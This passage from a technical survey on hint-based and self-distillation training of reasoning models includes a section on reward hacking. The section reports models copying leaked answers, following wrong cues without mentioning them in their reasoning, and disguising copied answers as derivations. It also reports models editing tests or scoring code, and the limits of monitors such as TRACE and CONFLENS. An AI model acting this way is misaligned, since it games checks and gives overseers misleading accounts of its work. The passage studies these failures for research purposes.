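| The correct answer | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| The complete reasoning | 2.38 | 2.29 |

Much of the gain didn't require a reference. The polished solution added 1.3 points on similar problems, but this wasn't statistically significant after correcting for testing six versions. The complete reasoning, at nearly 5,000 tokens, was no better than the bare answer. References helped SmolLM3-3B more, and the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps. But by step 100, the model had fallen below its starting accuracy with or without a reference.

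In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) had the teacher and student, both copies of Qwen3-8B, answer directly, so that they no longer differed in mode. A teacher with no reference would then start out identical to the student, so all of the initial signal comes from giving the teacher a reference. The student averaged 35.6% on four mathematics benchmarks before training, 59.5% after training with correct references, and 67.6% after training with solutions to *other* problems. When the teacher was in thinking mode, students scored 59.4% if it had the correct reference and 60.3% if it had none.

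Shrestha and Tessier argue that OPSD may mostly recover reasoning behaviour that the base model already has in thinking mode. However, in the direct-answer runs, they capped each token's contribution at 0.0000001. A cap that low limits almost every token the teacher favours, and the rest of the update can then point away from the teacher, as the two-word example showed. The mismatched solutions may have led partly because of this cap. The thinking-mode result is less vulnerable to this problem because its cap was 0.06, although that also limits many tokens.

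A very short hint to the teacher can work. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with three kinds of hint. One names a method or theorem, one frames the problem without choosing a method, and one gives only the type of problem, in about 18 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions, using the best checkpoint for each.

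| Model | Before training | Full solution | Method | Framing | Type of problem | Answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

When the teacher saw only the type of problem, the student's gains were within 0.3 points of those from full solutions on the smallest model (1.7B) and slightly larger on the other two. Leaked answers can't explain this, because an audit of 1,200 problems found an equivalent of the answer in only 0.08% of the problem-type hints. Full solutions changed the teacher's predictions most at every model size, but they gave the best average only at 1.7B. Much of each gain may come from the teacher being in thinking mode while the student was not.

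These results fit poorly with Robert and Qader's ranking of privileged information by risk, in which the bare answer is the riskiest. They note that the evidence for this ranking is partial. In one study they cite, giving a stronger teacher the answer reduced a student's score from 63.0 to 59.5, while step-by-step hints raised it to 71.3. With self-distillation, the answer seems to have little effect.

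### Leaked content or a change of style

There are two explanations for the harm a privileged teacher does. Yang, Qin and colleagues attribute it to content. The teacher's predictions depend on facts from the reference, which the student has to guess or memorise. The other explanation is style. Whatever the solution contains, having it in the prompt makes the teacher more confident and concise, or leads it to mention the reference. The student then copies a style that suits someone who already has the answer.

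Hossain and colleagues provide evidence for both. They cut off the student's attempts partway through and let the model continue them with different material in its prompt. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B then reached the right answer.

| In the prompt | Attempts that had failed | Attempts that had succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the problem | 37% | 95% |
| Reference solution | 77% | 99% |
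| Answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |
| Empty reference section | 37% | 94% |

The solution's content matters, because the correct solution doubled the success rate on attempts that had been heading for failure, while an unrelated one gave no advantage. OPSD mostly trains on such attempts, since about 72% of the student's attempts never reached a correct answer.

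Most of the difference between teacher and student came from formatting and instructions rather than the reference's content. Hossain and colleagues divided up the KL divergence and attributed 55.0% to the thinking-mode format, 15.4% to the instructions and layout around the reference, and 29.6% to the reference's content. On Qwen3-4B, the content's share fell to 17.3%. They added these elements one after another, so a different order might change the shares.

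Their own method, OASIS, trains only on attempts that reached the right answer. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts at the problem, usually a failed one, instead of a written solution. OPSD's gain over the untrained model shrank from 3.05 points at 1.7B to 0.14 at 8B, while OASIS gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every size. However, OASIS generated 512 attempts per training step, compared with 32 for OPSD. It also learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and those problems were the original reason for using reference solutions.

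The most direct control is a solution to another problem, because it keeps a solution in the prompt but removes the relevant facts. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) uses this control and tells the teacher that the example isn't a hint for the current problem. An empty reference section also removes the solution's style but keeps the instructions. Omitting the section removes the instructions too, but leaves any difference in mode. Shuffling the lines of the correct reference keeps its facts but loses the order of the argument. On successful attempts, Hossain and colleagues found that shuffling changed the teacher's predictions less than any other substitution.

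A reference's source can matter separately from its content. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests three types of content from each of three sources: a larger model, the student's base model with an answer checker, and the base model without the checker. This design can separate harm from unfamiliar writing, which should vary with the source, from harm caused by what the text reveals, which should vary with the type of content.

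Most of these controls have been more informative about gains than about harm, because researchers ran them in settings where OPSD helped. The missing test is on long attempts with both copies in thinking mode, where Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall even when the teacher had only the correct answer. One group of students would have teachers with the correct solution, and another would have teachers with a solution to a different problem. If both groups lost accuracy, the presence of a solution would be enough to cause harm, but if only the first group did, the cause would be the solution's content. To test for memorisation as well, a third group's teachers could use a different correct solution each time a problem came up, so that memorising any one of them would no longer help.

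## Reward hacking with answers found in the prompt or the environment

Unlike a planned hint, which researchers know is correct and remove before testing, an answer left in the training data by accident may be wrong or may still be there at test time. For example, if a dataset numbers each problem with its own answer, a model can learn to copy the number. If the test problems are numbered the same way, its test score stays high, and its accuracy falls only when someone gives it a problem without the number.

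Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately built this flaw into a set of mathematics problems. They also cite a real case in which coding agents found solutions inside SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks.

An answer that a model finds may also be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a two-digit code. The prompt contains a 12-digit hint that has errors in its first ten digits but ends with the correct two. The checker tests only the last two digits, so copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the task.

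Suppose the model solves the task with probability p_s, copies the hint with probability p_c and otherwise fails. Expected reward is J = p_s + p_c. If each behaviour has its own logit, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_s} = p_s(1-J), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-J)$$

A model that copies 40% of the time and solves 10% of the time has a gradient of 0.2 on copying and 0.05 on solving. The more common behaviour grows faster, whether or not it is correct.

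### Rewarding a model for following wrong answers

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow cues that always pointed to wrong answers on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The seven cues included a sentence that attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, a line of metadata that listed it, and a short program that checked for it.

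On 90% of the training questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward only for choosing that answer. The other 10% had no cue, and the model earned a reward for the correct answer. Before training, the model got 73% of questions right without a cue. If its mistakes were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would earn a reward on about 15% of questions by ignoring the cues, and on about 97% by following every cue and answering the rest as before.

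The design follows *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to Turpin and colleagues, that paper showed that models can learn to exploit cues systematically while rarely mentioning it in their reasoning.

Turpin and colleagues tried two ways of preparing Llama before reinforcement learning. One trained it to ignore cues by giving the same reasoning with a cue as without one. The other, *verbalization fine-tuning*, trained it to say when a cue had influenced its answer. They found responses in which a cue had changed Llama's answer but the reasoning didn't mention the cue. Another model then edited the reasoning Llama had written without the cue, changing as little as possible, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the cue's answer. They trained Llama to imitate the edited reasoning.

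This preparation used only two of the seven cues. The table gives average percentages for the other five. A response counts as an undetected hack if it follows the cue without admitting it.

| Preparation | Admits the cue, before RL | Admits the cue, after RL | Undetected hacks, before RL | Undetected hacks, after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 11 | 9 | 88 |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 99 |
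| Learning to admit cues | 43 | 94 | 6 | 6 |

The "admits" columns cover only responses that the cue influenced. Without preparation, the cues influenced about 10% of responses before reinforcement learning. Afterwards they influenced more than 99%, regardless of preparation. Learning to ignore cues stopped working once the reward favoured following them, but learning to admit them lasted because the reward depends only on the chosen option, so admitting a cue doesn't lower it. Admissions probably became more common because a response that mentions the cue nearly always goes on to follow it and so earns the reward.

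Before reinforcement learning, the prepared model also rarely made false admissions, admitting to following a cue in only 3% of cases where one of the five cues had no effect. By the end, it admitted to following a cue almost every time. These admissions were usually true because it followed almost every cue, but they no longer helped to separate influenced answers from others.

In another run, Turpin and colleagues left three of the cues out of reinforcement learning. The rate at which the model followed those cues still rose to about 70%, so a model that learns to exploit some leaks may also exploit others that training never rewarded. On the three cues, the rate of undetected hacks was 15% for the model that had first been prepared to admit using cues, compared with 63% for the unprepared model.

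Accuracy without a cue also fell, from 73% to about 65% for the unprepared model, even though training rewarded correct answers without a cue on a tenth of the questions. The cause could be a habit of looking for cues or the many updates that rewarded wrong answers.

Asking a model to be honest is much less effective than training it to be. In Wang and colleagues' programming experiment, the prompt contained a correct solution, with instructions not to use it and to admit any cheating. The model learned to use the solution anyway, and another language model that checked its reasoning for signs of cheating rarely found any.

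### Removing the answer or changing it

The removal test for planned hints also works for leaked answers, but when it is applied to a single response, a failure without the answer can be due to chance. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, whether or not the prompt contains the answer. If it succeeds once with the answer and then tries once without it, it has a 70% chance of failing, even though the answer made no difference.

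Repeating the test helps, but less on harder problems. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row, and the chance rises to 43% if it solves the problem 10% of the time. Comparing success rates over many attempts in both conditions is safer than labelling each response by one retry.

The removal test can also miss a shortcut by chance. If a model follows every cue and otherwise guesses among four options, it will still choose the cue's answer a quarter of the time after the cue is removed, and the test will then detect no influence. Turpin and colleagues noticed this problem after training their models, so for the final evaluation they used two prompts with cues that pointed to different options. They counted a response as influenced only if the model followed both cues. A model that ignored cues and guessed at random would count as influenced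 in 6% of these tests, compared with 19% of removal tests.

Wang and colleagues likewise replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. They consider this stricter than removing the answer, but the two tests measure different things. A model that follows any answer it sees, but can solve the problem when it sees none, would fail the wrong-answer test and pass the removal test. The removal test is the relevant one for a planned hint, which is always absent at test time.

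However, a model that fails the removal test may still have the skill. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a model that had trained on problems numbered with their answers. One problem asked how many of 93 students took only mathematics, given that 70 took mathematics, 54 took a language, and every student took at least one. Without the problem number, the model correctly worked out 39, but then referred to answer options that didn't exist and changed its answer to 28. It had learned to override the result of its own calculation.

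### Cutting the reasoning short

A model can hide a copied answer behind plausible reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, a horse moves around a chessboard like a knight. It gains two carrots each time it lands on a black square and loses one carrot with every move. Its moves alternate between black and white squares, so its gains and losses are equal when it returns to its starting square. The prompt began with the answer, 0. The trained model calculated a profit of two carrots, commented on whether the route was possible, and concluded that the maximum was 0.

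Wang and colleagues' TRACE test detects such cases by cutting off the model's reasoning at several points, adding a marker that ends the reasoning, and making the model answer at once. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and averages their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that plots this average against the share of the reasoning completed.

For example, a model that can give the rewarded answer before it starts reasoning has an average reward of 1 throughout, so its score is 1. A model that reaches the answer only after 80% of its reasoning, and gets no reward before that, scores about 0.2. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

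The baseline for TRACE was a text monitor, a larger language model that reads the complete reasoning. Both were scored on F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. For a small Qwen model trained on mathematics problems with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

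That comparison may overstate TRACE's performance, because many of the honest responses were to prompts without a leaked answer. An honest model with an answer in its prompt might also repeat it if forced to stop early. Another comparison avoids this problem by giving hacking and honest models the same prompts, including the leaked answers. TRACE still did better than the monitor on both mathematics and programming.

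F1 doesn't give the false-alarm rate. If a detector catches 80 of 100 hacks and wrongly flags 20 of 100 honest responses, its F1 is 0.8. At the same error rates, if only 100 of 10,000 responses were hacks, it would flag 80 hacks and 1,980 honest responses. Such a detector could still help researchers choose which data to inspect. Wang and colleagues used TRACE this way, sorting responses into two groups by score. They then gave both groups to another language model, which correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers.

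TRACE raises false alarms when the model can answer an easy problem immediately but writes out long reasoning anyway. It misses hacks if the model was already exploiting the leak before training, because that raises the threshold. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach the model to hide the hack until the end of its reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

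They also made the leaked answer harder to use, for example by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. The model took longer to learn the shortcut, but it still ended up earning nearly full reward with up to three steps of arithmetic. The text monitor did better on these harder leaks because the model had to write out the arithmetic. Similarly, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in its *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that when a model needed its written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always revealed the clue to an automated monitor. The simplest leaks, such as an answer ready to copy, are therefore the hardest to see in the text.

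### Detecting an early commitment

TRACE needs a checker to score the early answers, and generating those answers takes time. CONFLENS, the method in "When Confidence Rises Too Early", avoids both. At the end of each reasoning step, it makes the model begin an answer and measures the entropy of its predictions for the next token. Low entropy means the model gives most of the probability to one token. If it gives one digit a probability of 95% and another 5%, the entropy is 0.20 nats, compared with 2.30 if all ten digits are equally likely.

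Zhang and colleagues tested both methods with correct answers in the prompt. In the "stated" setting, the model is untrained and the prompt includes a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value. In the "disguised" setting, the answer appears without explanation, for example as the problem's number, and the model has already learned through GRPO to exploit it. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Guessing again gives an AUROC of 0.5.

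| Task and hint | Text monitor, F1 | TRACE, F1 | CONFLENS, F1 | TRACE, AUROC | CONFLENS, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, stated | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| Mathematics, disguised | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.874 |
| Code, stated | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Code, disguised | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.774 |

CONFLENS was more than ten times as fast as TRACE, but neither method was reliable everywhere. An F1 of 0.63 is unimpressive, because flagging every response would score 0.67 if half of them were shortcuts. Both methods also had more difficulty early in training, when the model had only begun to exploit the answers and a warning would be most useful.

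The labels also limit how much these scores can show. Zhang and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if the model succeeds with the hint and gives a wrong answer without it. As the example with a 30% success rate shows, this can label honest responses as shortcuts, so a perfect detector would seem to make mistakes. Labels based on repeated attempts would better estimate both missed shortcuts and false alarms.

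Measuring the entropy of the model's predictions detected shortcuts much better than asking the model how confident it was. In several settings, the model reported lower confidence when it was taking a shortcut. Entropy measures how committed the model is to an answer, but not why, so a model that commits early may have recognised an easy problem.

### Using reasoning from a known answer as a bad example

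Detection alone doesn't change what reinforcement learning rewards. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models search for an answer and then check it, instead of deriving it, because only the final answer counts. A guess that might succeed is then always better than giving up, and a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. If this is right, the training reward has to depend on the reasoning as well.

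Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) propose such a reward, called HIPPO, in *To Reason or to Fabricate*. HIPPO addresses answers that a model memorised before reinforcement learning because the same problems appeared in its earlier training data. These leaked answers are in the model's weights, so editing the prompt cannot remove them.

One example is a medical question about a patient with whooping cough. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chose the right option but named the wrong bacterium. It then attributed the effects of the whooping-cough toxin to that bacterium and invented a reason for using the culture medium named in the correct option.

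HIPPO produces reasoning of this kind for comparison. When the model solves a problem without help, HIPPO gives the model the correct answer and samples eight more responses. A small language model then judges the unaided response against each of the eight. If the unaided response wins more than half of the comparisons, it earns a bonus.

Lin and colleagues derive this bonus from a more direct aim, which is to make the model's reasoning as different as possible from reasoning that starts from the answer. For a response z, problem x and answer h, the natural measure of this difference is

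$$D = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi(z \mid x,h)}\right]$$

This is hint reliance with its sign reversed, averaged over unhinted responses. Maximising it directly would be risky, because it has no upper limit and the model could raise it by writing text that is merely strange. Lin and colleagues therefore use the judge. If w is the average share of comparisons that the unaided responses win, they show that

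$$D \ge 2\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

An 80% win rate guarantees a difference of at least 0.18, and a perfect win rate guarantees only 0.5. The formula gives the same minimum for a 20% win rate as for 80%, so it doesn't ensure that the unaided reasoning is *better*, which depends on the judge.

The bonus adds 0.25 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. Suppose eight responses all have the right format. Two are wrong, three are correct but lose to the answer-given reasoning, and three are correct and win. Their rewards are 1, 2 and 2.25, which give GRPO advantages of about −1.69, +0.31 and +0.81. The update still reinforces the correct responses that lost, but less strongly than those that won. If all eight responses are correct and half of them win, the advantages are +1 for the winners and −1 for the losers. HIPPO therefore has its strongest effect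 on problems that the model always gets right, where memorised answers would otherwise leave no training signal.

To simulate memorised answers, Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,000 problems each in mathematics and medicine, mostly with answers alone and no reasoning. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems. After mathematics training, the model averaged 54.0% on five benchmarks with ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.5% with HIPPO. After medical training, it averaged 53.0% and 55.4% on six benchmarks. Most of the medical gain came from two small subsets of GPQA, a science question set, so it may not be reliable.

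Comparing a response with answer-given reasoning seems to help small judges. When Lin and colleagues asked three small models to judge one response at a time, two of them agreed with a much stronger model's labels only 53% to 54% of the time, close to guessing. In comparisons with answer-given responses, the same two judges had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.73, and the third reached 0.78, so many comparisons are still wrong. The stronger model's labels may also contain errors, since it also sees only the text.

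### Reports from real evaluations

In the experiments above, researchers plant one answer or cue at a time and usually train the model to exploit it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes reward hacking without a planted answer or cue. METR had tested its programming and AI research tasks on people and language-model agents, partly to make the tasks hard to cheat on. Recent models from several developers still raised their scores without doing the work, in some cases by obtaining an answer that the evaluation used to check their submissions.

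METR doesn't think the models misunderstood the tasks, because they showed awareness that users wouldn't want this behaviour and disavowed cheating when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested whether instructions could prevent hacking, using three puzzle games with a hidden solution that the models could access. Even when the prompt forbade hacking, the five models did not stop completely.

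In other cases that METR describes, models modified the tests or the scoring code, or exploited bugs in that code. They didn't need an answer, so removing answers from the environment wouldn't prevent this. A flaw in a scorer can also affect every task it scores, while a leaked answer helps on only one.

### How much applies to planned hints

The closest parallel is a planned hint that contains the final answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model with the answer in its prompt reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Disguising the answer with a little arithmetic only delayed the shortcut, so disguising the answer in a planned hint is unlikely to prevent it.

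A model given a partial solution still has to continue it. Three steps of arithmetic are much easier than the rest of a competition proof, so these experiments can't show how often models take shortcuts with a prefix. Turpin and colleagues' results are even harder to transfer, because they gave no reward for correct answers to cued questions, whereas a model that ignores a planned hint and solves the problem still earns full reward. Their 99% rate of following cues is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would depend on a planned hint.

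The detection methods need a different baseline for planned hints. A model given half a solution has less left to work out, so it may commit to an answer early even when it uses the hint as intended. Comparing it with its own unhinted attempts would make this look like reward hacking. A better baseline is the same model before training, given the same partial solutions. If the model commits earlier after training, it needs less written reasoning once it has the hint. This could be because it has become better at finishing solutions or only better at guessing how they end.

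## Withdrawing the hint during training

A shortcut that depends on a hint stops earning reward once the hint is removed, so an obvious remedy is to remove hints before training ends. But removing a hint too early makes every attempt fail again, so the problem provides no training signal, while leaving it in too long keeps training the model on a task it won't face at test time.

Most remedies change when a problem gets a hint or how much of the solution the hint reveals. Others change the update. HATCH, for example, lowers the weight of hinted rollouts as the model improves, and another option is to score a hinted rollout as if the model had written it without the hint. (HiLL's transfer weight acts earlier, by changing which hints the hint writer learns to produce.)

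### Hints only after failure

In SAGE, the method of Liao and colleagues, the model first attempts a problem without a hint, usually eight times. If every attempt fails, it writes a brief hint from the reference solution and tries eight more times. If those fail too, it moves to a more detailed hint, up to a third level. The update uses only the last group of attempts, and the model starts again without a hint the next time it sees the problem.

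In one of their examples, the problem is to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. These equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. The level-1 hint suggests rewriting the numerals as expressions in b. Level 2 adds that some combination of them cancels b. Level 3 gives the subtraction and leaves the model to compute the constant and list its divisors.

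A model that solves a problem 1% of the time without a hint has a 92% chance of failing its first eight attempts and needing a hint. At 10% the chance is 43%, and at 30% it is 6%, so hints become rarer as unhinted success rises, without a schedule. A model that improves only when it has a hint would keep failing the first eight attempts and keep getting hints. In Liao and colleagues' run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the number of problems per batch that needed a hint fell during training. This is direct evidence that unhinted success on the training problems improved, though some of the improvement may have come from problems that never needed hints.

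Searching through the levels is slow. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO. A faster version, SAGE-Light, took 1.2 times as long. It makes one group of attempts per visit to a problem and raises the hint level by one if fewer than 35% of the attempts on the previous pass succeeded. SAGE-Light has no rule for lowering the level, so a problem that has reached level 2 keeps at least a level-2 hint even if the model could now solve it with less help. Its average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points below SAGE's on the three models tested. The missing rule may partly explain the gap, but SAGE also generated many more rollouts.

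### Dropping hints at random and shortening them

Xie, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Mitigating Distribution Sharpening in Math RLVR*, withdraw hints in two ways at once. With dropout, a problem has a 75% chance of appearing without its hint each time it comes up. *Backward hint annealing* shortens the hints that remain, which are placed at the beginning of the model's answer and at first contain about 90% of a worked solution.

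Xie and colleagues sort the training problems into 100 buckets by solution length, a rough measure of difficulty. Each time the success rate with hints in a bucket reaches 64%, they shorten every hint in it by 5% of the solution, so 18 cuts remove the hints completely. When they used one preset schedule for all problems, hard problems lost their hints too early. The model went back to failing every attempt on more of them, and test accuracy stalled.

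The 64% threshold is one half plus a margin for chance, which Xie and colleagues computed from about 51 rollouts per bucket. But with 75% dropout, only about 13 of those rollouts have a hint and count towards hinted success. With 13 rollouts, the same formula would give a threshold of 77%. One lucky batch can therefore shorten a bucket's hints before the model is ready, and the method never restores text it has cut.

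They also varied the dropout rate. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B-Base's unhinted percentage scores, averaged over the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Visits without a hint | Pass@1 | Pass@2048 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2.7 | 70.0 |
| 0% | 6.4 | 68.9 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 68.9 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 70.0 |
| 75% | 9.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% (no hints at all) | 8.2 | 65.6 |

Shortening the hints during training was not enough by itself. Without dropout, the model had a lower pass@1 than a model that never had hints. The three competitions have only 90 problems in total, so small differences in the table mean little, but pass@1 rose with every increase in dropout up to 75%.

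A stronger training signal didn't guarantee a better result either. BREAD, the prefix-search method, left 8% of problems unsolved during the first quarter of training, compared with 56% for Xie and colleagues' method. But BREAD kept longer hints, and its pass@1 ended at 8.4%, barely above the 8.2% reached by training without hints.

The wording of the hints had a separate effect. Xie and colleagues' hints come from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which rewrites the student's attempts into a correct solution in the same style. When they used the larger model's ordinary solutions instead, average pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@2048 fell from 72.2% to 65.6%, a difference of six problems out of 90. This fits the view that unfamiliar text causes some of the harm from detailed hints, but the effect was inconsistent on a Llama model.

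### Matching the hint to the difficulty

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, set the length of each hint from the model's current unhinted success. They worked mostly on problems that combine images and text. The model makes eight attempts without a hint, and r is the share that succeed. The next eight attempts start from a prefix of a stronger model's solution, which covers roughly this share of it:

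$$w = w_{\max}(1-r)$$

The prefix shrinks as unhinted success rises. Its maximum length, w_max, is 0.2 of the solution for most of the image problems, so two successes in eight unhinted rollouts give a prefix of about 15%, or 465 tokens of an average 3,100-token solution. Half the rollouts never have a prefix.

Comparing all 16 rollouts as one GRPO group creates a new problem when the hinted rollouts succeed more often. Suppose two of the eight unhinted rollouts and six of the eight hinted ones succeed. The mean reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to −4 for the unhinted rollouts and +4 for the hinted ones, so overall the update discourages what the model wrote without the hint and encourages what it wrote with it.

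ADHint corrects this by scaling each advantage. It multiplies positive advantages by r̄/r_k and negative ones by r_k/r̄, where r̄ is the mean reward of all 16 rollouts and r_k is the mean reward of rollouts of the same kind, hinted or unhinted. In the example, an unhinted success now counts +2 and an unhinted failure −0.5, while a hinted success counts +0.67 and a hinted failure −1.5. The advantages now add up to +1 for each kind of rollout.

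Without this correction, hinted reward kept rising during training while unhinted reward collapsed. Zhang and colleagues say the model eventually lost the ability to reason without hints. Their benchmark results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, measured without hints, are hard to reconcile with that claim. The version with uncorrected advantages averaged 57.7%, only 0.9 points below full ADHint and above GRPO's 56.5%. The collapse may have been specific to the training problems, or the benchmark score may come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse was at its worst.

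Short hints worked best on this model. Its average was 58.6% with a maximum prefix of 20% and 58.0% with 40%. With 60%, it was 56.2%, no better than GRPO. Replacing the difficulty rule with a prefix that shrinks on a preset schedule gave 57.6%.

### Withdrawing hints on a timetable

A timetable is simpler because the trainer doesn't have to measure success to decide when to shorten a hint. QuestA's timetable has two stages, the first with longer partial solutions and the second with shorter ones. QuestA beat GRPO in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments, but not on the Qwen models that Le and colleagues trained without shortening the hint. The timetable may explain the difference.

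*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* withdraws hints on a separate schedule for each problem. Its method, PieceHint, uses GPT-4 to split the reference solution into steps and score each one for novelty, difficulty and how much the later steps depend on it. A problem starts with up to three of its highest-scoring steps as a hint. PieceHint removes the lowest-scoring remaining step after every second visit to the problem, so the hint is gone after six visits at most.

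One example is a puzzle about chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the geese stand on one foot and the chickens hide their heads, yet the number of feet minus the number of visible heads is the same as by day. There are 56 feet by day, and the question is how many heads are visible at night. The three highest-scoring steps are that there are as many geese as chickens, that chickens and rabbits together number 14, and that the visible heads belong to the rabbits and geese. With these steps, one substitution gives the answer, 14. The total of 14 is withdrawn first, and the equality between geese and chickens last.

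PieceHint removes each piece whether or not the model has learned to do without it. If a problem depends on one step that the model almost never finds, the model will go back to failing it every time after the sixth visit. The paper largely avoids this by training only on problems that the model already solves in 10% to 40% of attempts. With 16 rollouts, even a problem at 10% has an 81% chance of giving a mixed group without any hint. The experiments therefore don't test withdrawal on problems that never produce a reward, which were the original reason for using hints.

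### Crediting the policy without the hint

Instead of removing the hint from the input, a trainer can remove it from the update. The goal is to raise unhinted success using rollouts that the model wrote with a hint. *Importance weighting* does this by multiplying each rollout's contribution by how probable it is without the hint relative to with it:

$$\nabla J_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)}\big[w(y)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,h)}=e^{-\rho(y)}$$

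The weight is the exponential of minus the hint reliance. Xie and colleagues list *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) among the methods that use off-policy weighting or correction.

Suppose a solution needs one key step, which the model finds in 0.5% of attempts without a hint and 90% with one. After that step, the model finishes correctly half the time in either case, so it succeeds in 0.25% of attempts without a hint and 45% with one. A successful hinted rollout has a weight of 0.005/0.9, or about 0.0056, so it counts less than a hundredth as much as a success without a hint.

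Eight hinted rollouts contain 3.6 successes on average, with a total weight of 0.02. Eight unhinted rollouts contain 0.02 successes on average, each with a weight of 1, so the expected signal is the same. With the hint, nearly every group contributes a small amount of signal, instead of about one group in fifty contributing a large amount. This makes the estimate less noisy, but easier problems with full weight can still dominate the update.

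For long solutions, such as the physics rollouts that Yang measured, reliance is so high that the weights are practically zero. A trainer can instead weight each token by its own ratio, which keeps most weights near 1. In the example, the update would then train the model to finish the solution, but it would do least for the step that the hint was meant to teach, because the token that begins that step would still have a weight of only 0.0056.

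ADHint involves a similar choice because it also trains on the hint tokens. It weights each one by the model's current probability of writing it, so a token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.01. It then reduces the influence of hint tokens where the model is much more or less certain than in its own text.

Dropping the weight teaches the missing step at full strength, but the update no longer follows the gradient of unhinted success. Liao and colleagues tried this by sampling rollouts with a hint and scoring them without it. Average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% for SAGE, which keeps the hint for both sampling and scoring. Scoring without the hint isn't necessarily harmful, since Phan and colleagues' method and HINT also train on the original prompt, and both beat GRPO in their own tests. However, these methods differ from Liao and colleagues' variant in other ways. For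 example, Phan and colleagues use only improved responses as targets.

### How much withdrawal adds

Three of these studies compare withdrawing hints during training with giving them on nearly every problem. The table gives average accuracy without hints, as a percentage. The first two rows each cover six mathematics benchmarks and the last covers the three AIME competitions, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

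| Method | Before training | No hints | Hints throughout | Hints withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PieceHint | 55.5 | not tested | 60.8 | 62.6 |
| SAGE, on 4,500 hard problems | 53.3 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | 2.7 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 9.8 |

(In the last row, "hints throughout" means no dropout, although the hints still got shorter. The SAGE run without hints had half as many training steps as the run with constant hints.)

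In the first two rows, constant hints produced most of the gain, and withdrawing them added 1.8 and 0.9 points. In the last row, hints on every visit were worse than none. The size of the hint may explain the difference. SAGE's constant hint was a level-2 outline and PieceHint's was at most three steps, while Xie and colleagues started with 90% of the solution, which left the model very little to practise.

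In an appendix, PieceHint presents its 1.8-point gap as evidence against dependence on hints, although such dependence would produce the same gap. In the main text, the paper instead attributes the gap to over-reliance on fixed hints.

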